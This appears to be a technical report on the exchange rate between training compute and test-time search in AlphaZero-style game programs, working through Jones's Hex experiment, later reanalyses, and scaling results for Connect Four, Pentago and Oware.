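# How much extra training replaces decision-time search in board games

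## Training, search and playing strength: what is being traded

A program that plays chess, Go or a similar board game can find a good move by using knowledge it already has when the game starts or by searching during play. In modern programs, the knowledge comes from training and is stored in a neural network. To search, the program tries out possible continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to, and picks a move based on those evaluations. More training makes a program stronger, and so does more search, so up to a point each can make up for a lack of the other. How much more training does a program need to play as well without search as it did with search?

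For decades nearly all the computing effort went into search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined over a hundred million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second in chess, against 70 million for the champion engine Stockfish, and lost none of their hundred games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) credited the neural network, which steered the search towards the most promising lines. Learned knowledge can therefore replace much of the search, but the match doesn't show how much training replaces a given amount of search, because the programs ran on different hardware and one evaluation by a deep network takes far more arithmetic than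 one by Stockfish's handcrafted formula. Measuring this requires one family of programs in which training and search can be varied separately.

Engineers want to know the rate at which training replaces search because they have limited compute and must choose between a longer training run and more thinking per move. Safety researchers want to know it because it tells them how much extra training would make up for denying a system deliberation, meaning computation spent on a particular decision as the system makes it. The best-known figure comes from the board game Hex, where Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that ten times the training makes up for about a fifteenfold cut in search.

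### How an AlphaZero program picks a move

Jones and most others who have measured the trade used programs built on AlphaZero's design. It has a single neural network, which takes a board position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, the policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and the value $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Playing takes the least computation when the program runs the network once on the current position and takes the move with the highest probability. This is called playing with the raw network, and it involves no search.

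Tree search runs the same network many times before each move. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version that AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero. The program builds a tree with the current position at the root, moves as branches, and the resulting positions as nodes. For each move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores the prior probability $P(s,a)$ that the policy gave the move, the number of times $N(s,a)$ the search has gone through it, and the mean value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions beneath it. One pass of the search has four steps.

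1. Select. Starting from the root, the program follows the most attractive move at each position until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the prior probabilities for the moves available there, and the value output scores the position itself.
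4. Back up. It carries the value back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every move on the way and updating each mean. The sign flips at every step, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

"Most attractive" has an exact meaning, which goes by the name PUCT. At each position the program picks the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

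The sum in the numerator runs over all legal moves $b$, so it is the total number of visits so far. $Q$ is high for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the expression is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of this bonus.

For example, a position might have two legal moves, A and B, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The constant is 1.5, as Braun (2026) set it for a chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. After sixteen passes, the search has gone through A fifteen times, with a mean value of 0.10, and through B once, with a value of −0.10. The bonus for A is 1.5 × 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.30, and for B it is 1.5 × 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.60. The totals are 0.40 and 0.50, so the next pass goes through B even though B looks worse so far. That pass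 shrinks B's bonus, so if it returns another poor value, the search goes back to A. The constant varies a lot between programs. Jones, using a modified search on small boards, got the best results near 1/16, which puts much less weight on the network's prior probabilities and more on what the search has found.

When the passes run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the one the policy ranked first. Braun describes a network that at first prefers a move winning a pawn. Passes through that move reveal a dangerous reply, so the move's mean value drops and the visits shift to something safer. Traditional chess engines score a move by the single line that would result from best play by both sides, rather than by a mean, so one badly misjudged position can decide the choice. Silver and colleagues argued in the AlphaZero paper that when a program averages over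 all the positions it searches after a move, the network's errors tend to cancel.

Each pass adds about one node and requires about one network evaluation, so the number of nodes is the usual measure of how much a program searches. Some papers count simulations, visits or playouts instead, which this report treats as equivalent to nodes.

### Where the training data come from

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and learns by playing against itself, with search switched on for both sides. For every position in a game the program stores the position $s$, the search's own move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. The search probabilities come from the visit counts at the root, $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the most visited move dominates. During self-play the program also adds random noise to the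 prior probabilities at the root, so that the games do not all follow the same opening. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term is large when the value output is far from the game's actual result. The logarithmic term is large when the policy output differs from the search's output, and the term in $\lambda$ keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next round of self-play, where its searches produce better training targets, and the cycle repeats.

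In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe search as a "policy improvement operator". Search takes the network's raw move probabilities and returns probabilities that favour stronger moves, and training pulls the network's output towards these. The network is therefore trained to find, in one evaluation, moves that its earlier versions needed to search hundreds of nodes to find. If it weren't trained on search results, there would be much less reason to expect training to substitute for search.

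Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce the network, including the searches run during self-play. Test-time compute is the number of operations used to choose one move after training.

Most of the training compute in such systems is itself search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every self-play move and AlphaZero ran 800. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 to update the network, though the 64 were of a newer generation, so the ratio of chips is not a ratio of operations. On a much smaller scale, Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, counted about 2,000 forward passes (evaluations of a position) for each backward pass (the computation that updates the parameters). They accordingly left the updates out of their accounts and defined training compute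 as

$$C = S \cdot T \cdot F \cdot D$$

where $S$ is the number of update steps, $D$ the number of new positions generated per step, $T$ the number of simulations per move and $F$ the cost of one forward pass. Braun puts the chess run at roughly 100 billion simulations against 837 million presentations of a position to the learner, or about 120 to one. The 100 billion is an estimate, which rests on an assumed average of 500 fresh simulations per position.

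A program that plays without search has still learned from search. The extra training that makes up for not searching during play consists mostly of more searching, which the developers ran beforehand on other positions.

### Elo, and why it goes with the logarithm of compute

Comparing the two budgets requires a common measure of strength. Researchers use Elo, the rating system of tournament chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between two players. If player $i$ has rating $r_i$ and player $j$ has rating $r_j$, the expected score of $i$ is

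$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, which is ten-to-one odds.

Only the differences between Elo ratings affect predictions, so adding a constant to every rating in a set does not change the predictions. Players rated 3,000 in two different papers therefore need not be equally strong. Jones sets perfect play at zero, which gives weaker players negative ratings. Perfect play here means never giving away a theoretically won or drawn position. Elo also assumes that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings are useless there. Chess has a milder problem because strong players draw so often that the scale is compressed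 compared with Go or shogi, as Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote to the AlphaZero results.

The same system has an older form, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $\gamma$ and sets

$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

With $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$ this becomes the Elo formula. Neumann and Gros used the link to explain a pattern that earlier work had reported without naming it. Suppose strength grows as a power of compute, $\gamma = k\,C^{\alpha}$. Taking logarithms,

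$$r = 400\,\alpha \log_{10} C + 400 \log_{10} k$$

Elo plotted against the logarithm of compute is then a straight line, and each tenfold increase in compute adds $400\alpha$ points. With $\alpha = 1$, that is 400 points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of two thirds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 200 points, and the player with twice the compute has an expected score of only 59%. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can use such a line to work out before training how much compute a given strength will take. A program that plays perfectly cannot improve, however, and Neumann and Gros saw their curves flatten as play approached perfection.

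### Equal-strength curves and the exchange rate

The trade between training and search can be shown on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and test-time compute on the vertical axis, where each step on either axis is a factor of ten. Each point represents a given network playing with a given amount of search, and has an Elo rating. An equal-strength curve joins all the points with the same rating. It slopes downwards because a better-trained network needs less search to reach the same level.

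The exchange rate measures the steepness of that curve. It is the factor by which test-time compute can shrink, at equal Elo, when training compute rises tenfold. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds $a$ Elo points and a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds $b$, the exchange rate is $10^{a/b}$. The span is the range over which one kind of compute can replace the other.

An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose that ten times the training adds 210 points and ten times the search adds 300. The exchange rate is $10^{210/300}$, or about 5. A program that used to play with 1,000 nodes per move then keeps its strength at each of these combinations:

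| Training compute | Nodes per move |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1,000 |
| 10× | 200 |
| 100× | 40 |
| 1,000× | 8 |
| 10,000× | 1.6 |

Cutting search from 1,000 nodes to one, which leaves only the raw network, removes three tenfold steps of search and loses 900 points. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 210 points, so making up the loss takes about 4.3 such increases, or some 19,000 times the original compute. This estimate holds only if training keeps adding strength at that rate over the whole range. If training stopped adding strength after the first hundredfold increase, it could replace search only down to 40 nodes. The exchange rate up to that point would still be 5, but no amount of training would let this program keep its strength without search. Search can never go below one node, because choosing a move takes at least one evaluation.

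Unlike Elo slopes, the exchange rate between training and search does not depend on the rating scale. An equal-strength curve depends only on which combinations of training and search play equally well, so the curve stays the same even if draws compress the rating scale, as they do in chess. Exchange rates are therefore safer than Elo gains to compare between games.

Even at a good exchange rate, however, extra training may not reduce total compute, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose the original training in the example used as much compute as searching 100 million moves. Ten times as much training uses the compute of another 900 million searched moves and cuts the search on each move by four fifths, so it reduces total compute only after about 1.1 billion moves.

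That calculation assumes that the network stays the same size. Developers often use extra training compute to train a larger network, which needs more operations to evaluate each node. If the network in the example had needed twice as many operations per node, the fall from 1,000 nodes to 200 would have cut the operations per move by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. For the same set of programs, the exchange rate between training and search can therefore depend on whether search is measured in nodes or operations.

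## The Hex experiment: ten times the training for fifteen times less search

The best-known estimate of how much training replaces search came from a study with a different aim. The largest training runs had become too expensive for most researchers to repeat, and Jones wanted to know whether small experiments on a simple problem could predict the results of large ones on a harder problem. Earlier work had established scaling laws for language and image models, which are smooth curves relating a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Jones wanted to scale the problem along with the model, so he chose Hex, a game whose difficulty he could raise in small steps. Jared Kaplan, who led an influential paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested the comparison of training with search, which was a small addition to the study.

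In Hex, two players share a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each owns one pair of opposite sides. They take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and the stones never move or leave the board. The first player to join their two sides with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Draws cannot occur, because a full board always contains a winning chain. With perfect play, the player who moves first always wins. Human players often compensate with the pie rule, which lets the second player swap places after seeing the opening move. Jones left this rule out and had every pair of programs play both colours equally often, so a match between two perfect players ends level, with each winning the games in which it moves first.

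Hex has simple rules but is hard to play well, and according to Jones computers overtook human players on large boards only in 2020. Widening the board makes the game harder without changing the rules. The simple rules also make Hex easy to run quickly on a graphics card, where Jones kept about 32,000 games going at once. Chess, Go and shogi have minor rules, such as castling, that complicate a program and make bugs more likely. An existing program called MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which provided a standard for the top of the scale.

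### Two hundred networks on seven boards

Jones used boards from 3×3, the smallest he considered interesting, to 9×9, the largest on which MoHex could serve as the standard. He trained about 200 networks on them with his own fast version of AlphaZero, which searched 64 nodes for every move of self-play. The networks differed in length of training, depth (number of layers) and width (neurons per layer). Depth and width varied in powers of two, from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

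He used preliminary tests to set a maximum network size for each board, along with limits on the number of training positions and the number of operations. A run ended when it hit either limit. He saved snapshots of the network at exponentially increasing intervals during each run, and a run that reached the operation limit produced 21 of them. Each snapshot is a player with a known amount of training, so 200 runs yielded 2,800 players.

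Each run used a single RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, and training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. On the 9×9 board, the fastest run took about three hours to reach −50 Elo on Jones's scale, where perfect play is zero. A player at that level scores 43% against a perfect opponent.

To rate the snapshots, he played them against each other in matches of 1,024 games, half with each colour. The tournament comprised about 700 million games and took about 100 GPU-hours on two more cards. For two equal players, a match gives a standard error of only about 11 Elo points. Large gaps are harder to measure. A player 1,200 points behind wins about one game in a thousand, so a direct match can barely distinguish a gap of 1,200 points from one of 1,600. Ratings that far apart depend on chains of matches through players in between, which assumes that strength is transitive.

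The top snapshots then drew even with MoHex over 128 games, and Jones set MoHex's rating at zero Elo. Despite the even score, the snapshots could still be about 50 Elo points weaker than MoHex. That error would shift every rating on a given board by the same amount, so it would not change the measured trade-off between training and search.

### How strength grew with training

Jones plotted each training run's Elo against the logarithm of training compute. The curves were roughly S-shaped, starting at the level of random play, climbing, and then levelling off. For each amount of compute, he took the best rating that any snapshot had reached, which gave one curve per board, called the compute frontier. A small network forms the frontier at low compute, and larger ones take over as compute increases. This part of the study used 64 nodes per move in both training and the rated games.

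The frontiers had such similar shapes that he could fit all seven boards with five numbers. With $n$ for the width of the board and $C$ for training compute in FLOP, the fitted model is

$$\text{plateau} = -270\,n + 570$$

$$\text{incline} = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

$$\text{Elo} = \min\big(\max(\text{incline},\ \text{plateau}),\ 0\big)$$

The plateau is the rating of random play, which is all that a very short training run can achieve. Along the incline, more compute increases playing strength. The last line clamps the prediction between random and perfect play. On the 9×9 board, the plateau is at −270 × 9 + 570 = −1,860. The incline starts there and reaches zero when $510 \log_{10} C = 8{,}270$, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

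The last two columns below come from doing the same arithmetic for every board. The earlier columns show the limits Jones set for his runs.

| Board | Largest network (layers × neurons) | Compute limit (FLOP) | Random play (Elo) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 × 2 | 10¹² | −240 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4×4 | 4 × 16 | 10¹³ | −510 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 5×5 | 8 × 16 | 3 × 10¹³ | −780 | 7.0 × 10¹² |
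| 6×6 | 8 × 128 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | −1,050 | 4.9 × 10¹³ |
| 7×7 | 8 × 512 | 10¹⁶ | −1,320 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8×8 | 8 × 512 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | −1,590 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9×9 | 8 × 1,024 | 10¹⁷ | −1,860 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

A player that moves at random wins about 20% of its games against a perfect player on the smallest board, so there is very little to learn there, but it would win only roughly one game in 45,000 on the largest.

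Jones summarised the fit in several rules of thumb, some of which match his own parameters better than others. He put the slope at 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, rounded from the fitted 510. He also found that perfect play takes seven times as much compute for each step up in board width. This follows from the model, since widening the board by one lowers the incline by 430 points, and recovering them takes $10^{430/510}$, or 7.0, times as much compute. The 9×9 board is six steps wider than the 3×3, so perfect play on it takes more than 100,000 times as much compute.

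His rule is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. He noticed that the same odds arise in a toy game where each side draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. The fit gives a somewhat larger advantage. Its slope is 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, so doubling compute adds 510 × 0.301, or about 154 points, which means a score of 71%. A score of two thirds would require a slope of 400, exactly what the toy game predicts, but the measured slope is a quarter steeper. A player therefore needs only about 1.7 times its opponent's compute to win two thirds of its games. "Roughly two thirds" is still a fair description of 71% for many purposes.

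Two other figures differ more from the fitted model. Jones wrote that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each step in board width, but the fitted plateau falls by 270. He also wrote that the compute needed to improve on random play at all grows fourfold per step. In the model, that threshold lies where the incline crosses the plateau, and it grows by a factor of $10^{(430-270)/510}$, or 2.1. The published figures are also inconsistent with one another. If the threshold rises fourfold while the compute for perfect play rises sevenfold, the incline lengthens by a factor of 7/4 per step. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 120 points, not 500. The paper's text may describe an earlier version of the fit. These discrepancies don't directly affect the exchange rate, which came from separate measurements on the 9×9 board, but they are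 a reason to treat the paper's round numbers as approximate.

The study's main claim, that results on small boards predict results on large ones, does not depend on those figures. When Jones fitted the model only to the smaller boards and used it to predict the frontiers on the larger ones, the error shrank exponentially with each board he added to the fit. Strength also rose smoothly, without sudden jumps at particular amounts of compute or board sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* points out that the slope stays the same on every board. But that regularity concerns only training, since Jones varied the amount of search at test time on only one board size.

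### The same networks with more and less search

For the extra experiment, he had some of the snapshots trained on the 9×9 board play again with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the program plays from the raw network, without search. The largest tree was eight times the size of the 64-node tree used in the main study.

Each snapshot had the same parameters, learned from 64-node self-play, whether it played with one node or 512, so every difference in Elo along a curve comes from the search at test time. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) stresses this point and reuses one of the curves, from a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The paper proposes a general formula for scaling curves, which extrapolated accurately to the rest of this curve after being fitted to part of it. Strength therefore increased predictably with search for that network, though a single curve over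 such a short range is a weak test.

More search improved play substantially. For each snapshot, the gain followed an S-shaped curve, like the gain from training. The curve has to flatten as play approaches perfection.

Jones measured both training and test-time compute, then drew curves of equal playing strength for several Elo levels. On logarithmic scales, the curves were close to straight lines. Along a curve, ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed to about a fifteenth, until the search was down to a single node.

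A straight line on logarithmic scales means a power law. If $T$ stands for test-time compute, the combinations that give equal strength satisfy

$$\log_{10} T = \text{constant} - 1.18 \log_{10} C$$

where 1.18 is the logarithm of 15. Multiplying $C$ by 100 divides $T$ by 225, and multiplying it by 1,000 divides $T$ by about 3,400, provided the search was large enough to be cut that far. In the Hex experiment it never was. From 512 nodes to one is a factor of 512, so with a network of fixed size a little over two tenfold increases in training cover the whole range that Jones tested.

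He had expected computing at test time to use far fewer resources than computing during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other.

### The price of removing search

Combining the exchange rate with the training slope shows how much a tenfold increase in search is worth in Elo, a figure that the paper does not state. While both budgets are raising strength steadily, the rating has the form

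$$r = a \log_{10} C + b \log_{10} T + k$$

where $a$ and $b$ are, as before, the Elo gains from ten times the training and ten times the search, and $k$ is a constant. Since $10^{a/b} = 15$, $a/b$ is 1.18. With $a = 500$, $b$ comes to about 425 points. Doubling the search is then worth 128 points and a score of 68%. Curiously, the two-thirds rule that Jones stated for training fits search better.

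Suppose now that someone forbids the program to search. The price of the ban is the factor $F$ by which training compute must grow to regain the lost strength. If the ban cuts test-time compute by a factor $S$, the program loses $b \log_{10} S$ points, and the extra training brings back $a \log_{10} F$. Setting the two equal gives

$$F = 10^{\,\log S / \log 15} \approx S^{0.85}$$

For a search of 64 nodes, the logarithm of 64 is 1.81. Dividing by 1.18 gives 1.54, and $10^{1.54}$ is about 34. The other rows are calculated the same way.

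| Search removed | Elo lost | Training compute needed to regain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nodes to 1 | 128 | 1.8× |
| 8 nodes to 1 | 384 | 5.9× |
| 64 nodes to 1 | 768 | 34× |
| 512 nodes to 1 | 1,151 | 200× |

The last loss is more than 60% of the distance from random to perfect play on the 9×9 board. The fastest run to reach near-perfect play on that board with a 64-node search took about three hours, so a run 34 times as long would take about four days on the same graphics card.

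Because the exponent is below one, the training factor is always smaller than the search factor it replaces, but the exchange reduces total computation only after a very large number of moves. If a program has learned from two billion positions of self-play, the limit for the 9×9 runs, with 64 nodes searched at each, increasing its training 34-fold means searching another 66 billion positions. The raw network then uses one evaluation per move instead of 64. It must play about 67 billion moves to save as many evaluations as the extra training used. This estimate leaves out the operations that update the network, which would raise the figure further.

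The formula rests on fewer assumptions than the Elo figures do. The Elo losses in the table hold only on the steep part of the S-shaped curves, where each tenfold increase in search adds the same number of points. Near perfect play, removing search lowers Elo by less than the table gives, but more training also adds less. As long as both gains flatten together, the equal-strength curves stay straight, and replacing a given factor of search takes the same factor of extra training. The formula requires this trade-off to stay constant all the way down to one node, and Jones reported that it roughly does.

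It also assumes that each node takes the same amount of computation before and after the extra training. Jones compared networks of many sizes, and his equal-strength curves count operations rather than nodes. If the longer-trained network needs four times as many operations per evaluation, going from 64 nodes to one cuts the operations per move only by a factor of 16. With $S = 16$, the formula gives about 11 times as much training instead of 34. Making up for a ban on search therefore takes less extra training if the developer may use a larger network, although the program's single evaluation then takes more computation than one node did before.

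The exchange rate comes from players that fall short of perfect play, so using it to estimate the training a raw network of the same size would need to play perfectly is an extrapolation. On the 9×9 board, the fitted frontier reaches perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations with a 64-node search. Replacing that search with training would take 34 times as many operations, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷, which is over five times the limit Jones set for his longest runs. At that limit, 10¹⁷ operations, the formula and the fit together predict a raw network rated about −380, which would win one game in ten against perfect play.

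### How much weight the fifteenfold figure can bear

Jones presents the figure as approximate. He wrote "about 15×" beside the chart, gave no error margin, and said in the paper's introduction only that test-time compute falls "by a similar factor" to the rise in training compute. The uncertainty matters more the further one extends the line. If ten times the training replaces a factor of 10 in search, removing a 64-node search would take 64 times the training. If it replaces a factor of 20, removing the same search would take about 24 times. For 512 nodes, the range is from 512 times down to about 120, so the order of magnitude holds for small searches but is doubtful for large ones.

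The experiment's code also had a bug in the calculation of a constant called lambda. The bug probably explains why the best setting for the exploration constant, 1/16, was so far below the values that other programs use, and it probably affects the published results too. All the runs had the same bug, so the snapshots can still be compared fairly with each other. But the exchange rate depends on how much strength each additional node adds, and a correct search might change that. Only rerunning the experiment would show whether the rate would rise or fall.

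Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search only in Hex, on one board size. He remarked that the smoothness of his training curves might be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules. The exchange rate is even less certain to generalize, because he did not compare it across board sizes. Chess and Go have longer games and more varied positions, so a network has more to learn from extra training and search has more to find. The exchange rate could therefore be different in those games.

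The networks were also very small. The largest, with eight layers of 1,024 neurons, has roughly eight million adjustable weights. They were fully connected, meaning every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. AlphaZero's network is convolutional and applies the same pattern detectors across the whole board, so what it learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others. A fully connected network has to learn the shape separately in each part of the board. Extra training might well do more for a convolutional network, so that less of it would be needed to replace search, but the Hex data can't show whether this is true.

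All of the networks learned from games played with a 64-node search. The figure of 34 times the training therefore applies to a program that can search freely during training but not during play. A developer who also had to avoid search in training would need a different method. *Resource-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Board Games* (2026) describes one, KLENT, which trains without look-ahead. It changes the policy gradually, rewards the network for keeping its choice of moves varied, and trains the value output on a blend of the results seen after different numbers of moves. In tests on five games, including Hex, KLENT learned more efficiently than the existing methods the paper compares it with. Jones's exchange rate may not hold for such networks, because it was measured only on networks that had learned to imitate a search.

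## What reanalysis and other small games add

Jones's equal-strength lines are straight, so they give the same exchange rate between training and search for weak and strong programs. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) took Jones's data and code, tested Hex networks of different sizes with different numbers of search nodes, and fitted curves that could bend. In their fit, training replaces a lot of search while programs are weak, less as they get stronger, and none at perfect play.

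### Two S-curves in place of a straight line

Their formula adds up two contributions to a program's rating, one from training and one from search:

$$\text{Elo} = E + \sigma_C(\log C) + \sigma_M(\log M)$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $M$ is the number of nodes searched per move, and $E$ is a constant. Each $\sigma$ is an S-curve with constants of its own:

$$\sigma(x) = a\Big[(x_0 - x_1) + d_0 \log\big(1 + e^{(x-x_0)/d_0}\big) - d_1 \log\big(1 + e^{(x-x_1)/d_1}\big)\Big]$$

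The published version lacks a bracket. In the version above, $a$ multiplies the whole expression, so that it sets the steepness of the curve.

Well below $x_0$, both logarithmic terms are close to zero and the curve is flat at $-a(x_1 - x_0)$. Between $x_0$ and $x_1$, it climbs by $a$ points for each unit of $x$. Beyond $x_1$, the two logarithmic terms grow at the same rate, so the curve levels off at zero. The constants $d_0$ and $d_1$ control how gradual the bends are. When both S-curves have reached zero, more training or search no longer raises the program's rating, which is then $E$. On Jones's scale, $E$ is zero Elo, the rating of perfect play.

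The exchange rate between training and search is constant as long as both curves climb steadily, as in Jones's fit. If the training curve flattens first, each further tenfold increase in training adds fewer points and so replaces less search.

Villalobos and Atkinson took this kind of curve from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which describes scaling as a series of straight segments, on logarithmic scales, joined by smooth bends. That paper fits one of Jones's test-time curves and also Neumann and Gros's Connect Four results, where it predicts the held-out points well whether the horizontal axis shows training compute, training data or network size. But the method has trouble predicting bends beyond the fitted data. In four-digit addition, performance turned sharply upwards at about 415 training examples, and the prediction was accurate only if the fitted data included runs with at least 720.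 Someone who had tested only weak Hex programs would probably not have foreseen that the exchange rate changes near the highest level of play.

### How the rate changes with strength

Villalobos and Atkinson report how far the trade between training and search stays efficient in each direction, rather than the exchange rate at single points. They count it as efficient wherever the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1.

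At low strength, ten times the training makes up for cutting search about fortyfold. At high strength, forty times the training makes up for cutting search only about thirteenfold, an average of roughly fivefold less search for each tenfold increase in training. The next table compares the training needed to make up for each cut in search with the amount that Jones's constant rate would give.

| Strength of play | Cut in test-time compute | Extra training, Villalobos and Atkinson | Extra training at Jones's rate |
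|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40-fold | 10× | 23× |
| High | 13-fold | 40× | 9× |

By this reckoning, Jones's figure is too low for weak programs and too high for strong ones. Fitting a single straight line to a rate that falls from 40 to 5 would give about 14, the geometric mean of those numbers, which is close to Jones's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two fits used different selections of networks.

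Villalobos and Atkinson found that above −500 Elo, larger networks were not enough, and programs had to search more nodes to improve further. A player rated −500 scores about 5% against a perfect opponent. At perfect play, training and test-time compute can no longer be traded for each other, and only one combination reaches that level with the least of both.

The range narrows because, in the additive formula, a program's distance below perfect play is the sum of what it loses through too little training and what it loses through too little search. Suppose that a program without search loses 500 points however good its network is. It can still reach a rating of −800 if it loses no more than 300 points through poor training. A program rated −200 loses only 200 points in total, so it has to search, and the developer can only choose how to divide those 200 points between the two shortfalls.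 A program rated zero can have neither shortfall, so the developer has no choice to make.

This conflicts with extrapolations of Jones's straight lines. At the compute limit of his longest 9×9 runs, the lines put a raw network at about −380, better than Villalobos and Atkinson's fit allows for any amount of training. The two also differ on how much search is worth. Jones's rate and training slope imply that going from one node to 512 adds about 1,150 points on the steep part of the curves. But if the ceiling for raw networks is −500 and the contributions add, search can give any network at most about 500 points.

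### Why the two fits differ

Each of Jones's curves shows the least compute that reached a given rating with a network of any size. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted their formula only to networks that followed one scaling policy, a fixed rule for how network size and training length grow together, because the formula's constants change with the policy. This separates the effect of search from the effect of choosing a different kind of network, whereas Jones's curves combine them.

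Using a fixed policy also affects the shape of the equal-strength curves. More training then comes with a larger network, so the minimum test-time compute, which is that of a single network evaluation, rises with training compute. At high strength, the curves eventually turn upwards, and a developer who keeps scaling up training gets a program that uses more compute per move for the same rating. Searching more nodes does not raise training compute in the same way, because it leaves the network unchanged.

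The additive formula may set the ceiling on raw networks too low. It assumes that a given increase in nodes adds the same number of points to a weak network as to a strong one. If search adds 500 points to weak networks, the formula puts the best raw network 500 points below perfect play, even if real networks could get closer. Evidence for the ceiling must therefore come from measurements near the top of the scale, not from the fit. Villalobos and Atkinson plotted such measurements against their curves but gave no error margin for the −500 figure. It seems safe to believe that training does less and less near perfect play, but exactly where it stops replacing search is much less certain.

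They expect spans to shrink mainly where systems approach perfect performance, and to stay roughly constant where improvement can continue for many orders of magnitude. If they are right, the −500 limit could be a feature of small games that programs can master completely, and might matter less in Go or full-size chess.

### Cutting the cost of each evaluation as well

A developer can also save test-time compute by training a smaller network for longer, so that each evaluation takes less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had Hex data on both this tradeoff and the one between training and search. They found that the span of the two combined was close to the sum of their separate spans. Because spans are measured on a logarithmic scale, adding them means multiplying the savings. If one method cuts the number of evaluations per move by a factor of ten and the other cuts the compute per evaluation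 by a factor of three, the program uses about thirty times less compute per move. The extra training required multiplies in the same way.

The two methods combine well because one reduces how often the program runs its network and the other reduces the computation per run. In Hex, a developer who can shrink the network can therefore keep reducing operations per move after the search is down to one node. Villalobos and Atkinson consider this combination a special case and expect smaller gains from combining methods that work through the same mechanism.

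### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros studied two games that differ in the number of legal moves and in length. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A position has at most seven legal moves, and games in the experiment lasted 25 moves on average. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board, and they rotate one quarter of the board after placing each marble. A position can have up to 288 legal moves, but games in the experiment lasted 17 moves on average.

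They used fully connected networks, as Jones did, but kept the depth constant and varied the width from 4 to 256 neurons per layer. They trained every network for 10,000 update steps and repeated each run six times from different random starting points. The ratings come from matches among 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players, which searched 300 nodes per move in both training and the rated games. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, which they included as a check. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best network ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database of solved positions for the early moves.

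In both games, strength grew as a power of network size when training was abundant, and as a power of training compute when the network had the best size for the budget. With the compute exponent of 0.55, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 400 × 0.55, or 220, Elo points. The table also includes results from an appendix on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. The Oware figures are less reliable because of training problems described below.

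| Game | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Elo from ten times the training | Score with twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | – | about 1.3 | 520 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

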